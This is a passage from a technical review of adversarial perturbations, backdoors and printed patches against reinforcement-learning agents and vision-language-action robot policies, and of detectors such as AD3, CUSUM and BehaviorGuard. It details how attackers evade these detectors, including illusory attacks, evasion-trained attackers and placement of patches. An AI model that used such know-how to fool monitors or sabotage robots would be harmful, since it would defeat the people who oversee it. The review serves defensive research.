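In Breakout, some episodes under attack ended after only 112 steps, or about seven seconds. Tekgul and Marchal therefore shortened the initial wait to 60 steps and the window to 40, which left only 12 steps to spare in the shortest episodes. Breakout has four actions, so after 60 steps the agent has visited each row about 15 times on average. Chance alone then produces a divergence of about $3/30 = 0.1$ per row, almost half of the divergence under attack in the example. A threshold high enough to avoid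 many false alarms in clean games would therefore miss attacks.

### How much the evaluation shows

Tekgul and Marchal chose AD3's settings separately for each game and agent, by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Calculating this score requires attacked games. AD3 learns its table and threshold from clean play alone, but the percentile, the window and the waiting time came from a search for values that worked well against attacks. A defender who didn't know which attack to expect could not tune the settings in the same way. The paper also doesn't describe using separate games to choose the settings and to measure the results, so the published scores may be too favourable.

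The tests were also small, with ten episodes for each combination. A detector that catches only 74% of attacks would still catch all ten about 5% of the time. The Pong results are more convincing because AD3 made no mistakes across 15 combinations. They are good evidence that AD3 can detect persistent attacks in long, regular games.

A second experiment compares how often defended agents lose at Pong. AD3 has a losing rate of zero under all five attacks, at bounds of 0.01 and 0.02, while Visual Foresight and SA-MDP agents lose every game under some of them. But a game counts as lost only if the computer reaches 21 points first and AD3 has not raised an alarm, so a game in which the alarm comes when the agent is losing 20 to 0 is not counted as a loss. A detector that raised an alarm in every game, attacked or not, would also have a losing rate of zero.

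The comparison is also unfair to Visual Foresight because it does not count that method's alarms and requires the agent to play each game to the end. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that detection and recovery are separate aspects of defence, and they use the experiment to argue for combining them. The experiment shows that AD3 raised alarms before the agent lost, but it does not show that AD3 helped the agent play.

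### Attackers who avoid disturbing the table

Tekgul and Marchal designed AD3 for attackers who perturb the whole episode. They concede that an attacker who knows about AD3 could perturb fewer states, but argue that this would make the attack less effective. In the earlier example, affecting one step in ten would change the row to 0.77/0.23. The divergence would be only 0.003, less than half the value for the normal episode.

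If an attacker perturbs only some steps, the damage depends on which ones. Perturbing a random tenth of the steps in Pong might do little, but adding the pattern only as the ball approaches the paddle might still make the agent lose most of the points. Because the pattern is fixed, the attacker would need only a way to tell when to add it. Tekgul and Marchal did not measure how well AD3 detects such an attack.

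They also leave out attacks that lure the agent into a chosen state, which may need only a few perturbations. An attacker who can choose individual actions could even perturb every frame without being detected by AD3. CopyCAT has a separate pattern for each action, so with a large enough bound the attacker could draw each action at random from the learned table, regardless of where the ball was. The agent would play badly, but its sequence of actions would have the usual probabilities. A single fixed pattern doesn't let the attacker choose individual actions.

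### Taking the situation into account

The CopyCAT example works because AD3 does not check whether an action suits the situation. Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this for teams of agents. Each agent uses a recurrent neural network to predict a teammate's next action from its own observations. It then scores the teammate's last $w$ actions:

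$$c_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t}\ln\frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_a p_l(a)}$$

Here $p_l(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$ at step $l$, and $a_l$ is the action the teammate took. If the network gives "up" a probability of 0.9 and "down" 0.1, then "up" adds 0 to the sum and "down" adds -2.2. An average below a threshold triggers an alarm. Unlike AD3, this method penalises "down" only in situations where the network gives another action a higher probability.

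Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on four cooperative tasks, including two battles in the game StarCraft II. Its area under the ROC curve was at least 0.979 when the attacker controlled one agent's actions directly. When the attacker manipulated that agent's observations instead, the area ranged from 0.873 to 0.999.

This method would be harder to use with an agent playing alone. If the predictor received the same perturbed frames as the policy, it might predict the same wrong action, and the action would look normal. Teammates avoid this problem because they have their own observations, which Kazari and colleagues assume the attacker has not altered. A lone agent would need a separate source of observations, such as a second camera that the attacker cannot reach.

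*OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) also takes the situation into account, but uses a different test. Its detector learns from normal behaviour how good each action and state is, then checks whether an agent's actions are good choices and whether its successive states bring it closer to its goal. The paper targets anomalies such as taxi drivers taking detours, where the recorded states are accurate. Under an observation attack, the detector would need access to the true states.

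AD3 also requires a small set of distinct actions, which excludes most robots. Dividing each joint's movement into three ranges would give a five-joint robot 243 possible actions, and a table of action pairs would need 59,049 entries. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) instead predicts a normal distribution for a teammate's next action. The score $z_t$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted density at the actual action to the peak density. If the prediction is right, $z_t$ has a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $d/2$ in every situation, where $d$ is the number of values that make up an action.

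Because the normal mean is known in advance, the detector can look for a shift in it with CUSUM, a running total of deviations. The half of the test that looks for unusually low scores is

$$c_t = \max\left\{0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{-d/2 - z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}} - w\right\}$$

where $w$ is now a small allowance for ordinary variation. In the task Multiwalker, $d$ is 4 and $w$ is 0.5. In normal play the average score is -2, so the allowance keeps pulling the total back towards zero. If an attack lowered the average to -4, the total would rise by about 0.9 per step and reach 9 after ten steps. The other half of the test detects scores that are unusually high, which could catch an attacker who makes the agent too predictable. This method does not have to wait for a new table to settle in each episode, so it might suit short episodes better than AD3 does.

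### What evasion costs the attacker

Kazari and colleagues also measured how much less damage attackers do when they try to avoid detection. They used reinforcement learning to train attackers that controlled one agent's actions. One attacker tried only to lower the team's reward, while two others also tried to keep the detector's score near its normal mean. The table gives the average team reward, with the detector's area under the ROC curve in brackets.

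| Attacker | Multiwalker | Pistonball | World Comm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | -12.7 | 228.6 | 37.6 |
| Maximises damage | -107.6 (0.996) | 83.1 (0.999) | 26.7 (0.995) |
| Avoids detection, version 1 | -96.9 (0.929) | 95.5 (0.907) | 27.8 (0.992) |
| Avoids detection, version 2 | -89.6 (0.954) | 139.3 (0.876) | 30.1 (0.912) |
| Acts at random | -75.6 (0.995) | 202.1 (0.997) | 30.4 (0.677) |

In Pistonball, the second evasive attacker did 39% less damage than the attacker that ignored detection, and the detector still ranked most attacked episodes above clean ones. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. But in their own results for World Comm, random actions lowered the team's score by 7.2 points, about two thirds of the damage from the strongest attack, and the detector was not much better than chance at identifying them.

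These figures do not directly show how much an attacker would lose by evading AD3. The attackers could choose any action, which an attacker limited to faint perturbations may not be able to do. But they also faced a detector that considers the situation, which should be harder to fool than AD3. Nobody appears to have repeated Tekgul and Marchal's experiments with AD3 or tested it against an attacker trained to evade it. Kazari and colleagues cite Tekgul and Marchal's paper for its attacks but compare their own method with other detectors.

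### After the alarm

Tekgul and Marchal suggest that an agent should suspend or forfeit the episode when AD3 raises an alarm, if the task has a clear bad outcome to avoid, such as losing a game. They also propose using the alarm afterwards to investigate why another defence failed. AD3 cannot recommend a better action, because its table contains only typical sequences. Kazari and colleagues point out that in a team, the other agents could remove or replace the compromised one, or change their own behaviour to compensate.

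*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and automatically replaces some of the agent's actions. It targets backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. A trigger can be a fixed pattern, such as a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of the screen, but it works because the attacker trained the policy to respond to it.

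BehaviorGuard uses the probabilities that the policy gives to all its actions, not just the action it takes. At each step it calculates a drift score:

$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

The probability of action $k$ at step $t$ is $p_{t,k}$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean play. The method starts to intervene if the score exceeds its 95th percentile from clean play for five steps in a row. At each step while the drift lasts, there is a 50% chance that the method replaces the agent's action with a reference action, the most common one at the same point in earlier clean episodes.

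In Pong, the trigger lowered the agent's average return from 16.9 to 2.1, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 18.2. In Breakout, the return fell from 445 to 33, then rose to 518 with BehaviorGuard. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.90 in all four Atari games tested, including Breakout, where AD3 performed poorly. Action probabilities provide more information per step than the chosen action, which may help in short episodes. But a universal perturbation might be harder to detect than a backdoor, because it leaves the policy unchanged, while backdoor training changes how the policy behaves even without the trigger.

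The replacement actions might also work less well against a universal perturbation. BehaviorGuard selects them by time step, regardless of the current state. If an attack has already moved the paddle out of position, the action that was right at that moment in earlier games may now be wrong. About half of the agent's actions would still come from perturbed frames. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who deliberately keep the drift score low, and they note that the clean-play statistics may need recalibrating whenever the policy or its opponents change.

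## What evidence gathered over a whole episode can reveal

AD3 detects attacks from the agent's actions over an episode, but a defender can also use the observations. A universal perturbation may pass a test of a single input, but it leaves the same small error in every frame, so evidence of the attack accumulates over the episode.

### How a small offset adds up

Consider one pixel of a noisy camera image. Its value varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker always adds 0.01. In a single frame, the offset is a tenth of the normal variation, too small to notice. Averaging frames shrinks the random variation but not the offset, which is why an averaging purifier fails against a fixed pattern. For a detector this is an advantage, because the standardised shift grows with the number of independent frames, $n$:

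$$z = \frac{0.01}{0.1/\sqrt{n}} = 0.1\sqrt{n}$$

The shift is 0.1 after one frame, 3 after 900 frames (one minute at 15 frames a second) and 10 after 10,000 frames (about 11 minutes). Chance alone produces a shift of 3 or more in about one in 370 tests, and almost never produces one of 10.

If the attacker instead switched at random between +0.01 and -0.01, the pixel's average would not change, but its variance would rise by 1%. Confirming such a small rise with the same confidence would take about 180,000 frames, or more than three hours. Per-input attacks probably fall between these two cases, because their perturbations change over time but not at random.

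A defender who pooled all the pixels would need much less time. With 84 × 84 independent pixels, each shifted by 0.01, the sum of the squared shifts would be three standard deviations above normal after about five frames, even if the defender did not know the pattern. Real pixels are far from independent, and some hardly vary. In an emulated game such as Pong, most of the background is constant, so an exact comparison of pixel values could reveal either kind of perturbation in a single frame. Accumulating evidence over many frames matters more for cameras, robot sensors and other noisy inputs.

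Successive readings from such sensors tend to be similar, so evidence accumulates more slowly. If the correlation between neighbouring frames is 0.9 and decays geometrically with the distance between frames, 900 frames provide only as much information about the average as 47 independent ones. The standardised shift is then 0.7 instead of 3, and reaching 3 takes about 17,000 frames, or 19 minutes.

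The average can also change because the agent visits different states, which happens when it is attacked but also when an unattacked agent faces a new opponent. Conversely, an agent's corrections can hide an offset. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and its sensor reads one degree too high, the room settles at 19 while the sensor reads 20, so the average reading looks normal.

Finally, the defender needs a clean reference. If the attacker's pattern was already present when the defender recorded the reference, both averages contain the offset and their difference is zero. A short reference limits the test even if it is clean, because its average is uncertain. With 900 independent reference frames, the expected shift cannot exceed 3, however long the attack lasts.

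### Testing after every frame

A defender does not have to choose the number of frames in advance. Sequential tests update the evidence after each observation and raise an alarm as soon as it is strong enough. They measure the evidence by the log-likelihood ratio,

$$\ell(x) = \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the probability densities of the observation $x$ without and with the attack. CUSUM, the running total that some action detectors use, adds up these ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

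$$W_n = \max\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\}$$

For the pixel, with $x$ measured in standard deviations from its clean average, $\ell(x) = 0.1x - 0.005$. On average, the total falls by 0.005 per frame in clean play and rises by 0.005 per frame under attack. The average rise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, $D_{KL}(f_1\|f_0)$.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a shift of this size, starting at sample 500. CUSUM detected the shift 60 samples later with an alarm threshold of 2, but raised a false alarm at sample 112 with a threshold of 1. These results come from a single, lucky run. By a standard approximation, a threshold of 2 gives an average delay of about 240 samples and a false alarm about once every 1,000 samples of clean data.

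When false alarms must be very rare, the best achievable average delay is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{|\ln \alpha|}{D_{KL}(f_1\|f_0)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate per observation. CUSUM achieves this delay if the defender knows both distributions. Because the formula contains the logarithm of $\alpha$, a defender can make false alarms much rarer at a modest cost in delay. In simulations of a related test, *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reduced the probability of a false alarm from 12% to 0.00056%, while the average delay rose only from 7 to 28 observations. The shift there was a full standard deviation, ten times the shift in the pixel example.

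The same theory covers correlated observations if the average log-likelihood ratio settles to a constant after the change. The detector then compares each frame with a prediction from the previous one. With a correlation of 0.9, nine tenths of the offset cancels because both frames contain it. The table applies the CUSUM approximation to the pixel at 15 frames a second, assuming an exact model of the pixel and an attack that starts with the first frame.

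| Correlation between frames | Average time between false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | 53 seconds |
| 0 | 50 hours | 1.9 minutes |
| 0.9 | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 0.9 | 50 hours | 24 minutes |

These delays are for a defender who knows the offset. A defender who doesn't can use a generalised likelihood ratio test, which uses whichever offset best fits the data so far. This test needs a higher threshold because some offset will always fit random noise fairly well.

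### Trading damage for stealth

An attacker who knows about sequential tests can try to keep the divergence small. In *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) studied the trade-off between an attack's performance and its detectability when the attacker changes an agent's actions on their way to the environment. The agent observes the true states but does not know which actions were carried out. They argue that limiting the size of each change does not make such an attack hard to detect, because a small change can still produce state transitions that would be very unlikely after the intended action.

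Their measure of detectability is the information rate, the average evidence that each step gives the defender:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[D_{KL}\left(P^{\phi}(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot|s,a)\right)\right]$$

$P(\cdot|s,a)$ is the normal distribution of the next state after action $a$, and $P^{\phi}(\cdot|s,a)$ is the distribution when attack $\phi$ may replace that action. Halving the information rate $\mathcal{I}$ roughly doubles the delay before detection. Russo and Proutiere also show how to calculate an upper bound on the information rate of the least detectable attack that does a given amount of damage. A defender could use this bound to compare how detectable attacks are under different policies.

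In tests on a stock-control problem with uncertain demand, an attack optimised for both damage and stealth took about three times as long to detect as one limited only in size, although both reduced the agent's reward by a similar amount.

Russo and Proutiere proved that, for systems with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise, the best randomized attack balances damage and stealth better than any attack that is a fixed function of the state. A constant push on a motor is such a function, so an attacker who uses one gives up some stealth. If the push moves the state by 0.01 per step and the natural noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the information rate is 0.005, the same as for the independent pixel. The proof does not cover attacks on observations, which they leave for future work.

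### Illusory attacks

An attacker who controls the observations can falsify the evidence itself. Franzmeyer and colleagues define an attack $\nu$ as $\epsilon$-illusory if it minimises the agent's return subject to

$$D_{KL}\left(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\nu}\right) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of whole sequences of observations and actions in clean play, $\rho_{\nu}$ is the distribution under attack, and $\epsilon$ limits how detectable the attack is, not the size of each change. If the divergence between the two distributions is zero, the attack is a perfect illusory attack, and no test of the observations and actions can do better than guessing, however long it runs.

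The paper's simplest example has one decision and two possible states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. An attacker who always shows the agent the wrong state lowers its expected return from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees the first state two thirds of the time, twice as often as it should. A perfect illusory attacker always shows the wrong state when the true state is the first, but only half of the time when it is the second. The agent then sees the first state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, exactly as in clean play, so it cannot detect the attack. Its expected return is 1/6, so the attack does slightly less damage than always showing the wrong state.

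For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues exploited symmetry. In CartPole, the pole is equally likely to start leaning either way. The attacker first shows the agent a mirror image of the true state. Each later observation comes from a simulation that applies the agent's action to the previous false observation. The agent therefore balances a simulated pole that behaves normally, while the real one falls.

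They trained $\epsilon$-illusory attackers by reinforcement learning and tested both types against a detector that predicts the next state and feeds its errors into CUSUM. The table gives the agent's return and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged. The standard attack minimises the return without regard to detection.

| Task | No attack | Standard attack | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
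|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | -189 (3.2%) | -1,387 (100%) | -980 (3.6%) | -1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | -1,644 (100%) | -241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | -762 (95.6%) | -261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The standard and $\epsilon$-illusory attacks could change each observation by a total length of at most 0.2, after scaling by the largest observed value, and the perfect attacks by at most 1. Evading detection barely reduced the damage in CartPole but reduced it much more in Hopper, where the perfect attack lowered the return by only 29%. With a limit of 0.05, the detector still detected 76% to 100% of the standard attacks on these tasks and at most 1.5% of the $\epsilon$-illusory ones.

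The $\epsilon$-illusory attacks evaded this detector, but the results don't show that they were close to undetectable. Training replaced the full divergence with a simpler penalty on the distance between each false observation and the one normal dynamics would predict. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the attacked episodes but 3.1% of clean ones, which suggests that the false observations may have been too predictable. A test that also flagged unusually small prediction errors might catch them.

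Ten graduate-level students who didn't know the study's purpose watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and judged whether each showed the same system as an unattacked introductory video. They marked 34% of clean videos as different, compared with 32% under $\epsilon$-illusory attacks and 81% under the standard attack. With so few people and so many false alarms, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between clean and illusory videos. The CartPole clips were only ten frames long, which gave viewers little chance to accumulate evidence.

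### When a constant offset can be illusory

Franzmeyer and colleagues did not test a constant offset, but their definition makes it possible to work out when one would be undetectable. Let the attacker add $b$ to every state, so that the agent observes $o_t = s_t + b$. If $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, the observations have their normal distribution only if, for all the observations that can occur,

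$$p_0(o-b) = p_0(o) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(o'-b\,|\,o-b,a) = P(o'\,|\,o,a)$$

The first condition is that shifted starting states look like normal ones. The second is that the system moves from shifted states as it does from normal ones. The policy adds no further condition, because it responds to a given observation in the same way with or without the attack.

An ordinary measurement such as position or brightness can never meet the first condition exactly. A distribution that stays the same when shifted by $b$ would have to give equal probability to infinitely many adjacent intervals, but probabilities must add up to 1. A measurement that wraps around, such as a compass heading, can meet the condition. If a ship starts in a random direction, has only a compass and turns in the same way whatever its heading, adding 10 degrees to every compass reading leaves the distribution of readings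 unchanged but sends the ship 10 degrees off course.

An offset that meets only the second condition can still be very hard to detect. On a flat floor, a robot moves the same way wherever it is, so a constant error in its measured position changes only the likelihood of its first reading. If starting positions have a standard deviation of 1 and the offset is 0.05, a defender would need 3,600 episodes to reach a standardised shift of 3. Longer episodes would not help unless the robot reached a wall or another landmark. The offset could still be harmful, for instance by making the robot turn too late. But if the attack began partway through an episode, the robot's position would seem to jump by 0.05, which might stand out against smooth movement.

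For a system with linear dynamics, $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is random noise, the evidence is easy to calculate. The error in predicting the next observation from the previous one is

$$o_{t+1} - Ao_t - Ba_t = w_t + (b - Ab)$$

The offset shifts the prediction error at every step unless $Ab = b$. A constant error in position meets that condition, but one in velocity does not. If a robot's velocity reading is 0.05 too high and each step lasts 0.1 seconds, the position changes by 0.005 less than predicted at every step. If the noise in position has a standard deviation of 0.01, the standardised shift reaches 3 after 36 steps, which take less than four seconds. The test also works when the agent visits unfamiliar states, as long as the model remains accurate there.

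A universal perturbation is usually easier for a good sequential test to detect, because a fixed pattern leaves the same inconsistency every time. An attacker who recomputes the perturbation at each step can instead make each false observation follow from the last. In CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues shifted two readings by constant amounts. Both readings determine how the pole moves next, so a detector with an accurate model should in principle have been able to detect the shifts.

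### Recurrent, statistical and latent-space detectors

In practice, the defender has to learn the normal dynamics from data. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, trained recurrent networks to predict a range of likely values for each measurement. Their detector averages the distance between the actual observation and 40 sampled predictions, and uses CUSUM to decide when to raise an alarm. They tested it on seven simulated control tasks with four kinds of sensor fault and four kinds of physical change.

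For sensor faults, the area under the ROC curve was at least 0.979 in six of the seven tasks and 0.740 in the other, with an average delay of three to seven steps. But the detector raised false alarms on 7% to 17% of normal steps in these tests, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use. Replacing the network's memory with a window of recent observations lowered the area averaged over all faults from 0.89 to 0.78 in one task and from 0.87 to 0.80 in another.

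None of the faults was an adversarial perturbation. One multiplied some sensor readings by a constant, so the error grew with the reading, and another set them to zero. The random noise averaged 2 in Acrobot and 1 in CartPole, so it included a constant offset, but this was much larger than the 0.05 that harmed agents in CartPole. Each fault also began partway through an episode, after the network had seen clean observations, whereas a pattern present from the first frame would be in the network's memory throughout.

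*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated moon lander. Its closest test to a fixed perturbation shifted every measurement by up to two standard deviations and increased its spread. The best detector, which estimates how common each state is in clean flights, reached an area of 0.997. However, a shift that large can be detected without accumulating much evidence. The test also altered recordings of finished flights, so the agent never reacted to the false readings.

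An ensemble of models that predict the next state was the best detector, scoring 0.874 on average across all nine kinds of fault. Illusory attacks evaded this same type of detector. CUSUM came last at 0.495, no better than chance. In theory it is the best test for a lasting shift, but only when the distributions before and after the change are known. A lander's readings change greatly during a normal descent, so deviations from a fixed average probably build up in clean flights too.

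Another detector measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, but its scores mostly reflected how far the flight had progressed. It appeared to do well until Mittag and colleagues compared attacked flights with clean ones at the same time steps, when its area under the curve fell to 0.539. Any test that accumulates evidence over an episode needs this kind of comparison.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces DEXTER, which computes time-series statistics from the observations and checks for unusual combinations of them. The paper focuses on noise in which successive errors resemble each other. A constant offset is the extreme case, but an attacker would choose the offset's direction to change the agent's actions, whereas noise is random.

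Latent-space detectors, such as the surprise measure in DreamerV3, apply similar tests to a network's compressed representation of the input. Xiong and colleagues built a similar detector, but it measures the error after decoding. Compression could help by removing irrelevant variation, or it could discard the faint pattern too. Mittag and colleagues included an autoencoder, which averaged 0.705, and a test of how far each reading lies from the clean average, which scored 0.649. They applied the distance test directly to the lander's measurements, so its score is weak evidence of how it would perform on a network's representation of a camera image.

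Of the episode-level detectors, only AD3 has published results against universal perturbations designed to fool a policy. To test the others, an experimenter could calibrate each detector on separate clean episodes, add a universal perturbation from the first frame of the test episodes, and record how the detection rate changes as the episode gets longer. Repeating the test with per-input perturbations of the same total size would show whether universal perturbations are easier to detect.

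## Fixed perturbations and patches against robot policies

A printed pattern in a robot's workspace can be in view from the first frame, leaving no clean observations to compare with later ones. Unlike most game-playing agents, many robot policies learn by imitation, or behaviour cloning, in which training adjusts the network until it reproduces the actions in recorded demonstrations. Imitation uses no reward signal or critic, so a defence that compares predicted rewards with actual ones cannot be used. Researchers usually report the share of tasks the robot completes instead of a return. The largest of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements.

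### One pattern against five imitation algorithms

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) added universal perturbations to the camera images of five kinds of behaviour-cloned policy. Vanilla behaviour cloning predicts an action directly, while LSTM-GMM also uses earlier frames. Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) scores many candidate actions and picks the best. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and refines it into a series of actions. VQ-BET, a transformer, chooses from a learned set of short movements.

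For each policy, the attacker looked for the pattern that most increased the average training loss over the demonstrations. The bound on the pattern was 0.0625, about six times the 0.01 that ruins undefended Atari agents. A simulated arm had to lift a cube, move a can into a bin or fit a square nut over a rod. The table gives success rates without and with the pattern, over 150 attempts each.

| Algorithm | Cube | Can | Nut |
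|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| IBC | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BET | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

Only the cube result is much evidence that IBC is robust, because IBC almost never completed the other tasks even without the attack. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the way IBC samples actions gives it some redundancy. They argue that in Diffusion Policy, the same pattern affects every refinement step and shifts the whole series of actions consistently, so randomness in choosing actions would not cancel the shift. They did not test either explanation.

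They also added patterns computed for one policy to the inputs of others. On the cube task, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET succeeded at least 97% of the time, even when the pattern came from a separately trained copy of the same algorithm. On the nut task, patterns from such copies lowered their success to 12% and 10%. With patterns from other algorithms, Diffusion Policy succeeded at least 87% of the time on that task.

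In the paper's largest transfer effect on the cube task, LSTM-GMM fell from 95% to 11%, an 88% reduction. But random noise of the same size lowered it to 41%, so almost two thirds of the drop did not require an adversarial pattern.

Kalra and colleagues tested no defences but suggest adversarial training and input randomisation as future work. They also did not compare the fixed pattern with a per-input attack, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind of attack has an advantage against these policies.

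### How a patch differs from a constant offset

To add a faint pattern to the whole image, an attacker normally needs access to the camera's data. A patch only has to be printed and put where the camera can see it. It replaces part of the image:

$$\tilde{x}_t = (1-M_t)\odot x_t + M_t \odot R_t(p)$$

Here $x_t$ is the clean frame and $p$ is the patch. $R_t(p)$ is the patch as the camera sees it at time $t$, and the mask $M_t$ is 1 where the patch is visible and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The same image results from adding the perturbation

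$$r_t = M_t \odot \left(R_t(p) - x_t\right)$$

The patch $p$ is fixed, but $r_t$ may vary. If the camera is stationary, the lighting is steady and nothing moves in front of the patch, $r_t$ is constant. Averaging frames then will not remove the patch, and a frame predictor may copy it as part of the background, for the reasons given earlier. If the camera is on the robot's wrist, $r_t$ varies because the patch's position, size and angle in the image change as the arm moves.

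A patch can also change individual pixels by almost their full range, so robust training with a bound of 1/255 gives no guarantee against patches. A useful guarantee would have to cover changes of any size within a small region.

A printed patch is also a real object, so it disappears behind the arm when it should, and each camera sees it from the correct angle. Tests based on normal dynamics look for readings that contradict one another, which a real object need not produce. The defender can trust that the object is there without knowing whether it is harmful. Comparing the scene with a photograph of the empty workspace would reveal a patch, but would also flag every harmless new object.

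### Patches that transfer between models

Most of the patch studies use LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA, to compute a patch covering 5% of the image. The patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 0.5%, while a patch of random noise lowered it only to 71.7%.

They then tested the patch on models whose weights they hadn't used to design it. The success rate of one descendant of OpenVLA, fine-tuned on all four suites, fell from 98% to 6%. Versions that were each fine-tuned on a single suite fell from 97% to 44% on average. But π0, a VLA with a different architecture and training data, fell only from 92% to 86%. Larger patches reduced success more. In one comparison, the success rate was 80% with a patch covering 3% of the image and 21% with one covering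 10%.

The π0 result reflects the attack as well as the model. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) laid a 25-centimetre patch on the surface beneath an object the robot had to handle. The simulator rendered it correctly in both the main and wrist cameras. They computed the patch on FastWAM, a policy that also models how scenes change, and used it unchanged against four other policies. The table gives success rates over 400 attempts. Its fourth column shows results for Lu and colleagues' method, recomputed on FastWAM and placed the same way.

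| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Lu's method | Liu's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 81.0% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 74.5% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 66.3% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 49.0% | 26.0% |

This time π0 had the lowest success rate. The random patch accounts for about a quarter of π0's drop and more than half of FastWAM's, so some of the damage comes from having any strange pattern under the object.

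The patch's effect depended heavily on its position. At three other places on the table, the same patch left success rates between 50% and 91%. In tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object, and the robots completed only 7 of 300 attempts. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. An attacker can therefore choose which step to disrupt by moving the patch, without redesigning it. This test had no random patch for comparison, so it does not show how much the optimised design contributed.

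### Patches computed from the first few frames

An attacker may not have recordings of a whole task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only the first 10 to 40 frames, then kept the resulting patch fixed for the rest of the task. OSFW also uses only the start of an episode, but here the attacker also chooses where to put the patch. The attack still needs information from inside the model, such as its attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the image influences the model's processing.

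With 10 frames, OpenVLA failed 59% of its tasks on average, and with 30 frames it failed 81%. These rates include ordinary failures, which occurred in 23.5% of attempts in another study of OpenVLA on the same suites. LIBERO tasks allow 220 to 520 steps, so 30 frames are 6% to 14% of the maximum length. Going from 30 to 40 frames did not make the attack more effective. Wang and colleagues note that in short tasks, a longer wait leaves less time to disrupt the robot.

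Computing the patch took about 50 seconds on a high-end graphics card. The robot could finish much of a task in that time, so an attacker might do better to record an earlier run of the same task.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested patches designed to look like natural pictures and steer the robot towards a chosen action. Without a patch, OpenVLA's failure rate was 23.5%. A natural picture raised it to 39.5% before any optimisation. When the attacker could see only OpenVLA's actions, optimised patches raised the rate to between 79% and 86%, depending on the data used to design them. When the attacker had the model's weights, it reached 100%.

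### Results on real robots

Wang and colleagues printed an 18-centimetre patch and stood it in front of a real robot arm with an overhead camera. Over 50 attempts each, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres instead of a flat patch. They optimised its surface in simulation, using only the policies' outputs, and tested it on a real two-armed robot. Across five tasks, average success fell from 60% to 28% for π0 and from 43% to 18% for RDT, another VLA.

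Neither study reports a test with an ordinary poster or ball, so the results do not separate the effect of the design from that of an unfamiliar object. In Han and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary picture raised the failure rate by 16 percentage points. The drops of 60 and 50 points with the printed patch are much larger. The drops of 32 and 26 points with the ball are closer to 16, so it is less clear that the ball's design caused them.

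Lu and colleagues tested their patch on a real robot in three tasks, three times each, and the robot failed every time. This confirms that the patch can work outside simulation, but not how often, because there were only nine attempts and no success rates without the patch for comparison.

### Finding and covering a patch

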